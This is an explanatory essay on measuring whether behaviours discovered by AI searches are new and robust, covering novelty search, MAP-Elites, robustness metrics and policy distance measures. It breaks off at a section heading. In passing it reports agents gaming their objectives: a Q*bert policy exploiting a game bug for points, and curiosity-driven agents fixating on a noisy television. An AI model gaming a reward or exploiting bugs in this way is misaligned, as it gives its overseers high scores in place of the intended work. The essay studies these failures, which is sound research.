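# How to tell whether a behaviour discovered by an AI search is new and robust

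## What counts as a discovered behaviour, and what would make it new or robust?

Many artificial intelligence systems get their behaviour from an automatic search that generates a large number of candidates, scores each one, keeps the best and builds the next batch from them. Engineers write the search procedure and the scoring rule but not the behaviour itself, and the winning candidates sometimes act in ways that the people who started the search neither planned nor foresaw. Anyone who wants to rely on such a discovery, or to learn from it, will ask whether it is new, meaning that it has not turned up before, and whether it is robust, meaning that it will keep working when circumstances change. Both terms need precise definitions before anyone can measure them.

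### How a search arrives at a tactic

In an invented game, an evader and a pursuer run around a walled yard with one pillar in the middle. A round ends when the pursuer touches the evader or after 60 seconds, and the evader's score is the number of seconds it lasted. A *policy* for the evader is a rule that maps what it observes, such as both players' positions, to an action, such as running in a particular direction. The *simulator* is the program that plays out the round and returns the result used to calculate the score. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) gives the usual mathematical version, in which a policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, and its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If the evader earns one point per second and later seconds count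 in full, that sum is its average survival time.

Suppose a search produces an evader that circles the pillar, always keeping it between itself and the pursuer. The circling is a *tactic*, a recognisable pattern in what a policy does. The search returns only a policy and a score, so a person watching replays has to notice the pattern and name it. Many different policies could circle the pillar, and one policy might circle in some rounds and run for a corner in others. Experimenters test policies, but they usually want to make claims about tactics.

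Three kinds of search produce most of the known examples. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to high scores more likely. When a game needs an opponent, researchers often use *self-play*, in which the agent trains against itself or its earlier versions, and each improvement makes the next round harder. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play.

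*Evolution* needs no record of which action earned which reward. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) applied a very simple version to Atari games. The policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each iteration, the algorithm made 798 variants by adding random noise to those numbers, let each variant play one game, and used a weighted average of the 50 best as the starting point for the next iteration. In Q*bert, where a character hops between platforms, one of the resulting policies repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge instead of finishing the level. Each time it lost a life, but the enemy's death earned enough points to win the life back.

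In the newest kind of search, the policy is a program that a *language model* rewrites. The model tries to change the program in ways that might improve its performance, the simulator scores the result, and the better versions survive. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) did this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a shared computer memory. Each round evolves a program to beat all the previous winners, so the search combines evolution and self-play. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Dharna and colleagues, who had language models write policies for a two-dimensional pursuit game similar to the yard example.

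### New relative to what

A behaviour is new only relative to a *reference set*, the collection of earlier behaviours it is compared with. It counts as new when nothing in that set resembles it closely enough. For example, any child who has played tag around a tree knows the pillar tactic, but circling would still be new relative to the thousand policies a search had already tried if all of them ran for the corners.

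The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden identified the two reference sets that matter most. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she calls an idea psychologically novel if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before, and historically novel if nobody has had it before. Her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), defines historically novel ideas more cautiously, as those nobody has had before "so far as we know". For an AI search, the corresponding terms are *new to the search*, meaning absent from the system's own earlier attempts, and *new to people*, meaning absent from the human record.

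Boden's scheme, which was made for people, does not carry over exactly to machines. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied language-model agents that write machine-learning code for ten Kaggle competitions. They compared each solution with the agent's earlier solutions in the same run, at most nine, and with the public human solutions to the same task, between 877 and 3,747 per competition. In Boden's scheme, whatever is historically new must also be psychologically new, because history includes the thinker's own past. But a corpus of human solutions does not include the agent's past. If an agent produced the same method twice in a run and the method was absent from that corpus, the second instance would still be new relative to the human solutions, but not relative to the agent's own.

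A person's idea is psychologically new only if it differs from everything that person already knows. The list of attempts within one run leaves a bigger gap, because it omits whatever the system absorbed in training. A language model trained on text about children dodging round trees may well write a pillar-circling program on its third attempt. The program would be new to the search, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had devised the tactic itself.

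People often confuse novelty with surprise. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) separates them by what the observer compares an event with. Detecting novelty requires a memory of what has occurred before, while surprise comes from a mismatch between an event and an expectation. A grandmaster who opens with a beginner's trap surprises everyone, although the trap is old. If the builders of the yard move its walls out by a metre, the search may return a slightly wider loop that everybody expected but that appears in no record. An expert's surprise is therefore direct evidence about what the expert expected, but only indirect evidence about the record. Novelty can also come in degrees. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* measures it by how rarely a state has occurred, and again treats surprise as a failed prediction.

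Usefulness is another property, and Bhushan and colleagues measured it separately, as the share of the gap between a sample entry and the best human score that an agent closed. Their agents' solutions differed more from the human corpus than medal-winning humans' solutions did, but performed worse. This is what we would expect if different solutions are easier to find than better ones. An evader that spins on the spot, for example, may be unlike anything in the record without being useful. "Creative" combines these properties. Boden's 2009 article requires a creative idea to be novel and valuable, and the 2010 essay adds surprising. Boden concedes that "valuable" has many meanings, including useful, beautiful and simple, so people who disagree about what is valuable may disagree about whether a behaviour is creative even when they agree that it is novel.

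### Robust against what

Robustness is a relation too. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give it four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain that fixes which changes count, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ over a domain $D$ with tolerance $\tau$ if

$$d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)\big) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } m \in D,$$

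where $d$ measures a difference and $do(M=m)$ means that somebody sets the modifier to the value $m$. In the yard the target could be the evader's survival time, the modifier the pursuer, the domain a list of ten pursuers and the tolerance 15 seconds. Everyday talk of a "robust" tactic leaves the domain out, and Freiesleben and Grote point out that the concept is then hard to turn into a test.

Stability by itself asks for too little. An evader that every pursuer catches within three seconds is wonderfully stable. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this by presupposing that the system already works under the conditions of its training. For a discovered tactic the simpler course is to look at performance itself over a stated set of opponents or conditions. That yields a list of scores, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, which experimenters usually boil down in one of three ways:

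- the average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$;
- the average over the worst few per cent, or conditional value at risk, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$: the mean of the lowest $\alpha n$ scores, where $\alpha$ is the fraction chosen;
- the single worst case, $\min_i x_i$.

Suppose the pillar-circling evader meets ten pursuers and lasts 60, 60, 60, 60, 58, 57, 55, 50, 8 and 2 seconds. The first eight pursuers follow it around the pillar, and the last two double back. Its average score is 47, the average of its worst fifth (8 and 2) is 5, and its worst case is 2. A different evader, which never circles and only dodges at the last moment, lasts 44, 43, 42, 41, 40, 40, 39, 38, 37 and 36 seconds against the same ten pursuers.

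| Evader | Average | Average over the worst 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles the pillar | 47 | 5 | 2 |
| Dodges late | 40 | 36.5 | 36 |

The circler does better on the average and much worse on the other two measures. The comparison in the middle column also depends on the fraction chosen. With ten scores, the worst 10% is the worst case and the worst 100% is the average. The two evaders tie at 60%, with 38.3 seconds each.

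Andam and colleagues found the same reversal in practice. They ran five agents against 432 attackers, programs that had learned to distort what an agent observes. An agent with catastrophic failures ranked first on both the mean and the median, ahead of one that had none. In another comparison, on a simulated two-legged walker, their method did better than a rival over the worst 2% of attackers but worse over larger fractions. They advise using a small fraction where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one elsewhere. That seems right, and it means the ranking depends partly on a judgement about risk.

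The worst case is not always the right standard for robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes the trade-off for image classifiers. Training for the average case gives accurate but brittle systems, while training for the worst case gives robust ones that can be overly conservative and perform worse on ordinary inputs. The paper proposes requiring robustness to most disturbances instead of all. An evader built only to survive the most dangerous pursuer might likewise be caught many seconds earlier than necessary by the other nine.

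A behaviour can be new and score highly without being robust or tactically sound. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol was both new and sound. According to Google DeepMind, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but by Hassabis's account it proved decisive about a hundred moves later. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' search found a second Q*bert trick, in which the agent finished the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random, until the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. This trick was also new to them, but it depended on a bug in the game program, and the same policy scored poorly in 22 of 30 plays that differed only in their starting conditions.

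### Why neither set is ever complete

Each definition depends on a set that nobody can list in full. The human record includes games that no one wrote down and tactics that players pass on by word of mouth. Go has about $10^{170}$ possible positions, by Hassabis's figure, so even the largest archive of games covers almost none of them. Every claim that something is new to people therefore needs Boden's qualifier, "so far as we know". Nobody can list every possible challenge either. Kumar and colleagues tested their programs against 294 human-written ones, which is a large number for this kind of experiment but a tiny fraction of the programs that people could write.

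Dropping the list and demanding robustness everywhere does not help either. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, only behaviours that a system shows always or never can meet this demand. Here a behaviour counts as robust only if, wherever it occurs, it also occurs on every input within some fixed distance. If small steps of that size can lead from any input to any other, a robust behaviour that occurs on one input must also occur one step away, then two steps away, and so on until it occurs on every input. For example, an evader that turns left when the pursuer is near and right when it is far must switch somewhere, and close to that point a tiny change in the pursuer's distance will reverse the turn. Hornischer regards a probabilistic notion of robustness as a promising way out.

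Incomplete sets affect different measures differently. Adding to the reference set can bring a behaviour's nearest neighbour closer but never move it further away, so a claim of novelty can weaken as the record grows but never strengthen. Similarly, adding an opponent can lower the worst case but not raise it. Averages can move in either direction. Suppose the experimenter adds ten slow pursuers to the yard, and the circling evader outlasts them all for the full 60 seconds. Its policy has not changed and its worst case is still 2 seconds, but its average rises from 47 to 53.5 seconds and its average over the worst fifth rises from 5 to 28.75 seconds.

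## How is the difference between two behaviours turned into a number?

Measuring a behaviour's novelty requires a way to measure how closely it resembles the behaviours in the reference set. Most methods first reduce each behaviour to a *behaviour descriptor*, a short list of numbers that summarises what the policy did, and then calculate the distance between descriptors. Researchers must choose both the descriptor and the distance measure, and a different choice of either can change which of two behaviours counts as more novel.

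### Novelty search

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) built an evolutionary search around a measure of how much behaviours differ. Their *novelty search* ignores the task's goal and rewards each candidate only for behaving unlike earlier ones. They reasoned that rewarding progress towards the goal often leads a search into dead ends, because the steps that eventually reach a goal may at first move away from it.

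One of their tests used a simulated robot in a maze. The descriptor was simply the robot's final position, two coordinates. The *novelty score* of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}\big(\varphi(x), \varphi(\mu_i)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ turns a policy into its descriptor, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the policies whose descriptors are closest to that of $x$, and dist is the distance the researcher has chosen. The neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive* of earlier candidates. A candidate that scores above a threshold enters the archive, and the highest-scoring candidates become the parents of the next generation.

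Suppose the descriptor is the spot in the yard where the evader stands when the round ends, in metres east ($x$) and north ($y$) of one corner. The archive holds four earlier finishes, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 5), and $k$ is 2. A new evader finishes at (4, 4). Its nearest neighbour, (5, 5), is 1.41 metres away and the next nearest is 5 metres away, so its score is the average, 3.21. Another evader finishes at (2, 0), 1 metre from (1, 0) and 2 metres from (0, 0), so it scores 1.5. The evader at (4, 4) looks much more novel.

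If the descriptor is instead a single number, $x - y$, it measures how much further east than north the evader finished. The archive becomes 0, 1, −1 and 0. The evader at (4, 4) also becomes 0, so it coincides with two archive entries and scores 0. The evader at (2, 0) becomes 2, lies 1 and 2 away from its two nearest neighbours and still scores 1.5. Changing the descriptor has reversed the ranking of the two evaders, even though their behaviour is the same.

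The formula can't prevent this, because $\varphi$ discards information before the distance is calculated. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) describes the stages inside $\varphi$. The policy acts, its run produces a series of observations, and an "observer function" condenses the series into a descriptor. If two runs receive the same descriptor, no choice of distance can separate them.

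The choice of distance can also change which candidate counts as more novel. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used squared distances, which give more weight to far-off neighbours. If one candidate's two neighbours are 0 and 5 metres away and another's are both 3 metres away, the average distances are 2.5 and 3, but the average squared distances are 12.5 and 9, so the order reverses. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) point out that a squared distance is not a metric in the mathematical sense. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances of the two shorter steps add up to only 2.

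A behaviour's novelty score also depends on the archive it is compared with. As an alternative to Lehman and Stanley's threshold, *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) mentions adding randomly chosen candidates, so the same behaviour could score differently against two archives from the same search. Lehman and Stanley also tried limiting the archive to 250 entries, dropping the oldest to make room for the newest. The robot still solved their harder maze in all 40 runs, but dropping entries would weaken a claim of novelty. Novelty scores can rise when a reference set loses entries, and a tactic from early in the search could return later and count as new again.

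*BR-NS* (2021) scores novelty without the work of storing and searching an archive. One neural network turns each behaviour into a list of numbers, a second network trains to reproduce those lists, and the novelty score is the gap between the two outputs. The gap should be small for behaviours like those the second network has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. However, the reference set exists only in the second network's weights, so nobody can look up which earlier behaviour made a candidate score low.

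How well does the descriptor have to fit the problem? Lehman and Stanley tested this on the harder maze, which had dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39. They then varied the descriptor:

- With 200 positions along the route in place of the final one, which makes a list of 400 numbers, performance did not drop significantly.
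- With the maze divided into a coarse four-by-four grid, so that only 16 behaviours were distinguishable, the search needed about three times as many evaluations.
- With the distance to the goal as the only number, it solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

Even the 16-cell grid did better, so coarseness alone cannot explain that last result. The problem is that the distance to the goal merges all robots that finish on the same circle around it, including robots in quite different parts of the maze, whereas a grid square merges only robots that finish near one another.

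These experiments show which descriptors help a search reach a goal, but not which ones capture what people mean by a new behaviour. A descriptor that records only final position treats two robots as the same if they reach the same spot by different routes. Lehman and Stanley count that as an advantage, because it stops the search from rewarding aimless detours. Somebody who wants to know whether a robot has found a new route needs the longer list.

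For this reason, Lehman and Stanley hold that "this measure must be fitted to the domain". Raisbeck and colleagues object that the results then depend on the beliefs of whoever writes the descriptor, so the method is hard to separate from the person applying it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls characterising behaviours the most challenging aspect of novelty search. The objection seems right, but novelty scores are still useful when reported with the descriptor used to compute them.

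### Filling a map

Some researchers avoid distances and count types of behaviour instead. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, a *quality-diversity search*, which keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type instead of a single winner. The designer chooses a descriptor and divides its possible values into cells. The search runs each candidate, calculates its descriptor and finds the matching cell. It stores the candidate there if the cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score, which the new one replaces. The search then picks stored candidates at random, alters them slightly and tries the results in the same way.

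The finished map invites two questions: how much of it did the search fill, and how good are the occupants? *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) gives the standard measures. If $m(c)$ is the score in cell $c$, with zero for an empty cell, $n$ is the number of filled cells and $N$ the number of all cells, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad \text{total quality} = \sum_{c} m(c), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} m(c).$$

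Researchers usually call total quality the *QD-score*. Dividing it by $N$ gives the *reliability* of the map, which equals precision times coverage.

Suppose the yard has ten zones, and an evader's cell is the zone where it finishes. MAP-Elites fills seven zones with evaders that last 50, 45, 40, 40, 35, 30 and 20 seconds. An ordinary evolutionary search optimises only one kind of evader, which lasts 58 seconds.

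| Search | Coverage | Total quality | Precision | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 70% | 260 | 37.1 | 26 |
| Ordinary evolution | 10% | 58 | 58 | 5.8 |

*Optimisation and Illumination of a Real-world Workforce Scheduling and Routing Application* (2018) reports the same pattern in planning the jobs and routes of a mobile workforce. MAP-Elites often covered more than 70% of the map, while an ordinary evolutionary algorithm converged on a single solution and covered very little. But the ordinary algorithm reached the highest precision, because it concentrated its whole search on a few cells. Neither search is better in general, because coverage matters to someone who wants a choice of plans but not to someone who needs a single excellent one.

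Coverage is measured against the number of cells that can be filled, which nobody knows in advance. Some cells may be impossible to fill, for example because a zone of the yard is behind a locked gate. Mouret and Clune estimated the number of fillable cells by counting every cell that any run of any of their algorithms had filled. If all the searches so far have reached eight zones of the yard, a map with seven of them filled has 88% coverage. If somebody else's algorithm later reaches the last two zones, the old map's coverage drops to 70%, although the map hasn't changed.

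Total quality depends on how finely the designer divides the map. If each zone of the yard is split into four, and MAP-Elites again fills 70% of the zones with evaders of similar quality, its total rises from 260 to about 1,040. Reliability stays at 26, so it is safer for comparing maps of different resolution. But none of these measures counts tactics, because two evaders that circle the pillar the same way but finish on opposite sides fill two cells.

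### Actions, places, and the distance between places

Final positions are a sensible way to summarise behaviour in a maze or a yard, but it is much less obvious which few numbers would summarise what a team did in a football match. Many researchers would rather compare policies directly, either by the actions they choose or by the states they visit, where a *state* is a complete description of the situation, such as the positions of all the players. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, show that both approaches can fail badly.

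Their simplest example is a five-by-five grid. An agent starts at the top left and must reach the bottom right, moving only right or down, and five policies do this by five different paths. Policies 1 and 2 both move along the diagonal, while policy 3 follows the edge of the grid. To a person, 1 and 2 look alike and 3 looks different. Fu and colleagues calculated the distance for each pair with six measures:

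| Measure | Policies 1 and 2 (both diagonal) | Policies 1 and 3 (diagonal and edge) |
|---|---|---|
| Human intuition | small | large |
| Actions: Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite |
| Actions: Jensen–Shannon divergence over whole paths | log 2 | log 2 |
| Actions: share of visited states where the policies disagree | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Actions: straight-line (L2) distance | √7 ≈ 2.6 | 1 |
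| States: straight-line (L2) distance | 2√2 ≈ 2.8 | 2√6 ≈ 4.9 |
| States: earth mover's distance | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It is infinite if one policy gives zero probability to an action that the other takes. These policies never choose at random, so a single disagreement makes the divergence infinite, and small and large differences get the same value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most log 2, and it reaches that maximum here for both pairs because each policy follows exactly one path and gives every other path zero probability.

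The other two action measures put the pairs in the wrong order. The paths of policies 1 and 2 contain 16 steps in total, and the policies disagree at 8 of them, which gives 1/2. Policies 1 and 3 disagree only on the starting square, which counts twice because it lies on both paths, giving 2/16. The two agents then travel through different parts of the grid, but each policy also has a rule for the squares on the other's path, and in this example those rules happen to agree. The straight-line distance also depends on the number of squares where the policies differ, which is seven for policies 1 and 2 and one for policies 1 and 3. The table shows the square roots of these counts.

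The state measures match human intuition. Fu and colleagues calculated the straight-line distance by listing the coordinates of the squares on each path in order and measuring the distance between the two lists. The earth mover's distance pairs the seven intermediate squares of one path with the seven of the other so that the total distance between paired squares is as small as possible.

Comparing only *which* states two policies visit is not enough either, because it ignores whether those states are neighbours or at opposite ends of the grid. Policy 3 shares no intermediate squares with policy 4 or policy 5, so a measure based on overlap places both equally far from it. But policies 3 and 4 both stay near the upper edge, and a person would call policy 5 more different from policy 3.

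Fu and colleagues found a more realistic failure in Google Research Football, a simulated football game. One player stands idle in the team's own half, far from the attack. If that player starts choosing actions at random, a measure based on actions shows a big change in behaviour, although the team attacks exactly as before. A search required to find "different" strategies by this measure could succeed by changing only what the idle player does.

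They propose measuring the distance between states explicitly:

$$D(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \mathbb{E}_{(s, s') \sim \gamma}\big[g(d(s, s'))\big]$$

The formula measures the distance $d$ between a state $s$ that policy $\pi_i$ visits and a state $s'$ that policy $\pi_j$ visits, applies a function $g$ that preserves the order of distances, and averages the results over many pairs. The distribution $\gamma$ determines how the states are paired, but each policy's states must appear in the pairs as often as that policy visits them. If three policies keep an agent still at 0, 1 and 10 metres along a wall, a measure of overlap treats every pair of policies as equally different, while this formula can place the first two close together.

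The measured difference also depends on the choice of $g$ and $\gamma$. In one version, Fu and colleagues paired states at random and set $g(d) = -\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, with $\sigma^2 = 0.02$. Two identical states then contribute −1, two states 0.2 units apart contribute −0.37, and two states half a unit apart contribute −0.002, which is almost the maximum of zero. Beyond that point, extra distance barely changes the value, so this version partly brings back the problem the formula was meant to solve. Their other version, based on the Wasserstein distance (another name for the earth mover's distance), has no such plateau, but it requires training a neural network to estimate the distance.

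Fu and colleagues tested the measures in football by training four policies in sequence, each required to differ from the earlier ones, and counting the distinct strategies. In the corner-kick scenario, their two versions found 2.7 and 3.0 strategies on average, against 1.6 for a rival method based on actions and 2.0 for training four times from different random starting points. When they added the players' actions to the states in the first version, its average fell from 2.7 to 1.0, meaning all four policies used the same strategy. In an easier scenario with three attackers and one defender, both versions found 3.0 and random restarts found 2.7. The averages come from only three repetitions and can't exceed four, so this small gap means little, but the drop to 1.0 in the corner-kick scenario is harder to attribute to chance.

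*State entropy* estimates how widely a group of policies spreads over the possible states. It was used to compare strategies in a combat game, where different strategies tend to occupy different parts of the map. It was also the first measure tried in football, but there it was misleading. A group of four policies with four distinct passing patterns scored 0.0378, while a group that kept passing the ball to the same player scored higher, at 0.0397. Shooting from slightly different positions had spread the second group's states more than an extra pass would have.

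So they wrote a descriptor by hand. For each winning attack, their program recorded which player was nearest the ball at each moment, skipped moments when the ball was travelling between players, and merged repeats. The result is a passing route such as "player 2, player 5, player 3", and two policies count as the same strategy if their routes match. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but it relies on domain knowledge that a general measure should have made unnecessary.

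The case against action measures is also weaker in some settings. Fu and colleagues say the problems may not arise for a simulated walking body, where the actions are few and closely tied to the states that follow. Different actions in that setting nearly always produce visibly different movement.

### Comparing action sequences and answers to the same situation

Action measures remain popular because they need little knowledge of the game. *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (Jackson and Daley, 2019) describes each Atari policy by the string of buttons it pressed, with one character per frame and "x" for frames after the agent's death. It compares two strings by their *edit distance*, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

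They illustrate the advantage of edit distance with the strings x12345 and 12345x. A position-by-position comparison finds differences at all six positions, while a count of each character finds none. The edit distance is 2, because deleting the x at the front and adding one at the end turns the first string into the second. Edit distance therefore treats a routine performed one frame later as nearly the same routine.

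The computation needed for an edit distance grows with the square of the strings' length, so Jackson and Daley cut the strings into segments of 500 characters, compared matching segments and added up the results. This makes the measure less tolerant of shifts in timing. If a sequence of 5,000 button presses starts one frame late, two edits can repair the whole string, but the segmented version may need two edits in each of ten segments. In their experiments on four games, the search for novel button sequences produced policies that scored lower than those from the ordinary evolutionary search but behaved differently, in some games surviving longer or making more use of obstacles.

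An edit distance between button presses can still differ greatly from a spectator's judgement of how similar two behaviours are. An evader that circles the pillar clockwise and one that circles it anticlockwise may share hardly any actions, although most people would say they use the same tactic. Comparing programs by their code has the same problem, since two Core War programs can have different code but behave alike.

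A further option is to put both policies in the same situations and compare their answers. Raisbeck and colleagues write this as

$$d_X(a, b) = \sum_{s \in X} w_s\, d_{\mathcal{A}}\big(a(s), b(s)\big),$$

where $X$ is a chosen set of probe states, $a(s)$ and $b(s)$ are the actions that the two agents choose in state $s$, $d_{\mathcal{A}}$ is a distance between actions and $w_s$ is the weight of each probe. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, use a measure of this kind for a whole population: how often two members choose different actions in the same states, or how far apart their actions lie if the actions are continuous.

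The probes make the comparison fair because both agents face identical situations, but somebody has to choose and weight them, which makes the comparison subjective again. Using every state doesn't solve this, as Raisbeck and colleagues explain, because two agents may differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. For example, an evader's plan for a pursuer who climbs the pillar has no effect in a yard where nobody can climb.

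One solution is to let the agents choose the probes, the situations in which their actions are compared. Agent $a$ plays, and at every point along its path the researcher asks what the other agent would have done. A version of this is called a "backseat-driver metric". The differences are averaged over all the paths that agent $a$ produces, with later steps counting for less. The resulting distance is zero exactly when the two agents would produce the same behaviour.

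That makes it an excellent test of whether two policies are the same, but a less reliable guide to how different they are. In the five-path grid, policies 1 and 3 would disagree at one step of the journey and policies 1 and 2 at four, which again ranks the two pairs in the wrong order. The idle footballer's random actions would also count in full, because they occur in states that the team visits.

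### Descriptors that nobody writes by hand

If hand-written descriptors depend too much on the designer, a machine might learn them instead. Nisioti and colleagues describe how AURORA does this with an *autoencoder*, a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. AURORA trains the autoencoder on the observations that policies encounter and uses those few numbers as the descriptor. In the yard, nobody would need to choose between final position, distance from the pillar and number of turns.

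The designer still decides which observations go into a learned descriptor and how many numbers come out, but nobody chooses which features the training favours. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately, so it keeps whatever varies most, whether or not that matters for the tactic. If the observations include 50 leaves blowing around the yard and one evader, most of the descriptor may describe the leaves. It takes an experiment to discover what a learned descriptor leaves out, whereas a person can see at once what a final position leaves out. If the autoencoder continues to train during the search, novelty scores from the first and last days can't be compared directly because they are in different units.

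Fu and colleagues ran two relevant experiments, although their learned component was the network for the Wasserstein distance, not an autoencoder. In the three-against-one football scenario, they doubled the length of the state by adding random numbers, and the search still found 3.0 strategies on average, with no visible loss. For the walking body, they replaced the state with small camera images. The resulting policies differed by 0.62 on a separate measure of joint forces, compared with 0.71 when the network received the state directly and 0.53 for the best rival method. Learning from images lost some of the diversity, but not most of it.

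Using a vision-language model avoids even the training step, because the model is already trained. It has learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures to turn images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. ASAL, a 2024 system that searches for interesting simulations of artificial life, such as swarms and cellular automata, uses a model of this kind on pictures of each simulation. One of its modes is novelty search with these lists as the descriptor, so it looks for simulations whose lists are far from their nearest neighbours.

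Captions reflect distinctions people care about, so these distances may come closer to human judgement than distances between raw pixels do, though experiments with human judges are needed to test this. People still choose the descriptor, but indirectly, through the pictures they collected and the captions they wrote. A picture also shows the evader's appearance rather than its policy. Painting the evader blue could change the distances even if it behaved the same way, whereas a still image of it circling the pillar may be almost identical to one of it standing beside the pillar.

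### When the number becomes the reward

A poor measure does limited damage if a researcher calculates it once, after the search, and then watches the replays. But when a search maximises the measure, it will tend to find whatever raises the number most easily.

The standard illustration comes from research on curiosity. Raisbeck and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to predict the next state and gives the agent a bonus when the prediction is wrong, on the assumption that there is still something to learn from states the model predicts poorly. In an ordinary corridor, the model soon learns what comes next and the bonus fades. But suppose the agent finds a television showing random static. If each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best guess is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25, so the bonus never fades. The agent can then collect more bonus by watching television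 than by exploring, which is known as the *noisy-television problem*.

By Barto and colleagues' definitions, that bonus rewards surprise, not novelty. A bonus for rarely visited states does not necessarily help, because if each picture of static counts as a separate state, almost every picture is a first visit. Novelty search has the same weakness whenever random events can influence the descriptor, because the noise can make a lucky run look like a new behaviour.

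Novelty search can also fail without any randomness. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their harder maze, so the robot could leave it and keep going indefinitely. Novelty search had solved the closed maze in 39 of 40 runs, but it solved the open one in only 5 of 100. Outside the maze, a slightly different heading leads to a new final position, so a robot can score as novel without learning anything about walls. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved the open maze in only 2 of 100 runs. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* also says that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", and proposes letting a person guide the evolution alongside it.

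A cheaper reply is a *minimal criterion*, a test that a candidate must pass before its novelty counts:

$$\rho_{\text{mc}}(x) = \begin{cases} \rho(x) & \text{if } x \text{ meets the criterion} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the open maze, the criterion could be that the robot finishes inside the original walls. In the yard, it could be that the evader survives for ten seconds, which would exclude an evader that runs straight into the pursuer, even if it does so in a new way. Surviving longer earns no extra credit, as it would under a score for progress, so the search can still try unpromising ideas that meet the criterion.

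Setting the threshold takes judgement, because if no candidate in the first generation passes, every score is zero and selection becomes random. A strict criterion can also remove the intermediate steps that novelty search is meant to preserve. In Lehman and Stanley's account of how a two-legged robot might learn to walk, the robot first falls down in several different ways, and staying upright becomes the way to do something new only once those are used up. A rule that disqualified every fall would block that route at the start. A criterion such as "finishes inside the walls" also doesn't filter out meaningless novelty inside them, such as the changing images on a television.

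Fu and colleagues' search maximises the ordinary reward while requiring each new policy to be at least a threshold distance $\delta$ from every earlier one. Once a policy is far enough away, moving further earns no extra reward, so the search can no longer collect unlimited reward by moving ever further across an endless plain. They also prove that finding the policies one after another, with the required distance halved to $\delta/2$, yields at least as much total reward as the best set of the same number of policies that are all at least $\delta$ apart.

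The proof shows why the triangle inequality matters. Suppose the one-by-one search did worse. Then at some step $N$ it must have chosen a policy worse than each of $N$ policies in the best set. The search can have rejected those $N$ policies only if each lies within $\delta/2$ of one of the $N-1$ policies already found, so at least two of them must lie within $\delta/2$ of the same one. By the triangle inequality those two are less than $\delta$ apart, which contradicts the condition on the best set. This last step would fail with squared distances, because they don't satisfy the triangle inequality.

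Another approach makes candidates that behave similarly compete on performance. In Dominated Novelty Search, as Nisioti and colleagues summarise it, a weak candidate survives if no fitter one behaves like it. They combined this method with AURORA's learned descriptors and tested it on neural networks given a series of changing tasks. The added diversity helped populations learn new tasks, because they were more likely to already contain a network that suited the new task, but they also forgot more of the old ones.

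A number that has served as the reward is poor evidence that the search succeeded, because the search may have learned only to raise that number. In their walking experiment, Fu and colleagues therefore left joint forces out of the measure that drove the search and used them only for the final comparison. On that held-out measure, policies from their Wasserstein version differed by 0.71 on average, against 0.12 for a method based on the overlap of visited states. Requiring diversity lowered the reward. The four Wasserstein policies earned 3,763 on average, while ordinary training earned 5,299.

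## How can a behaviour be shown to be new to people?

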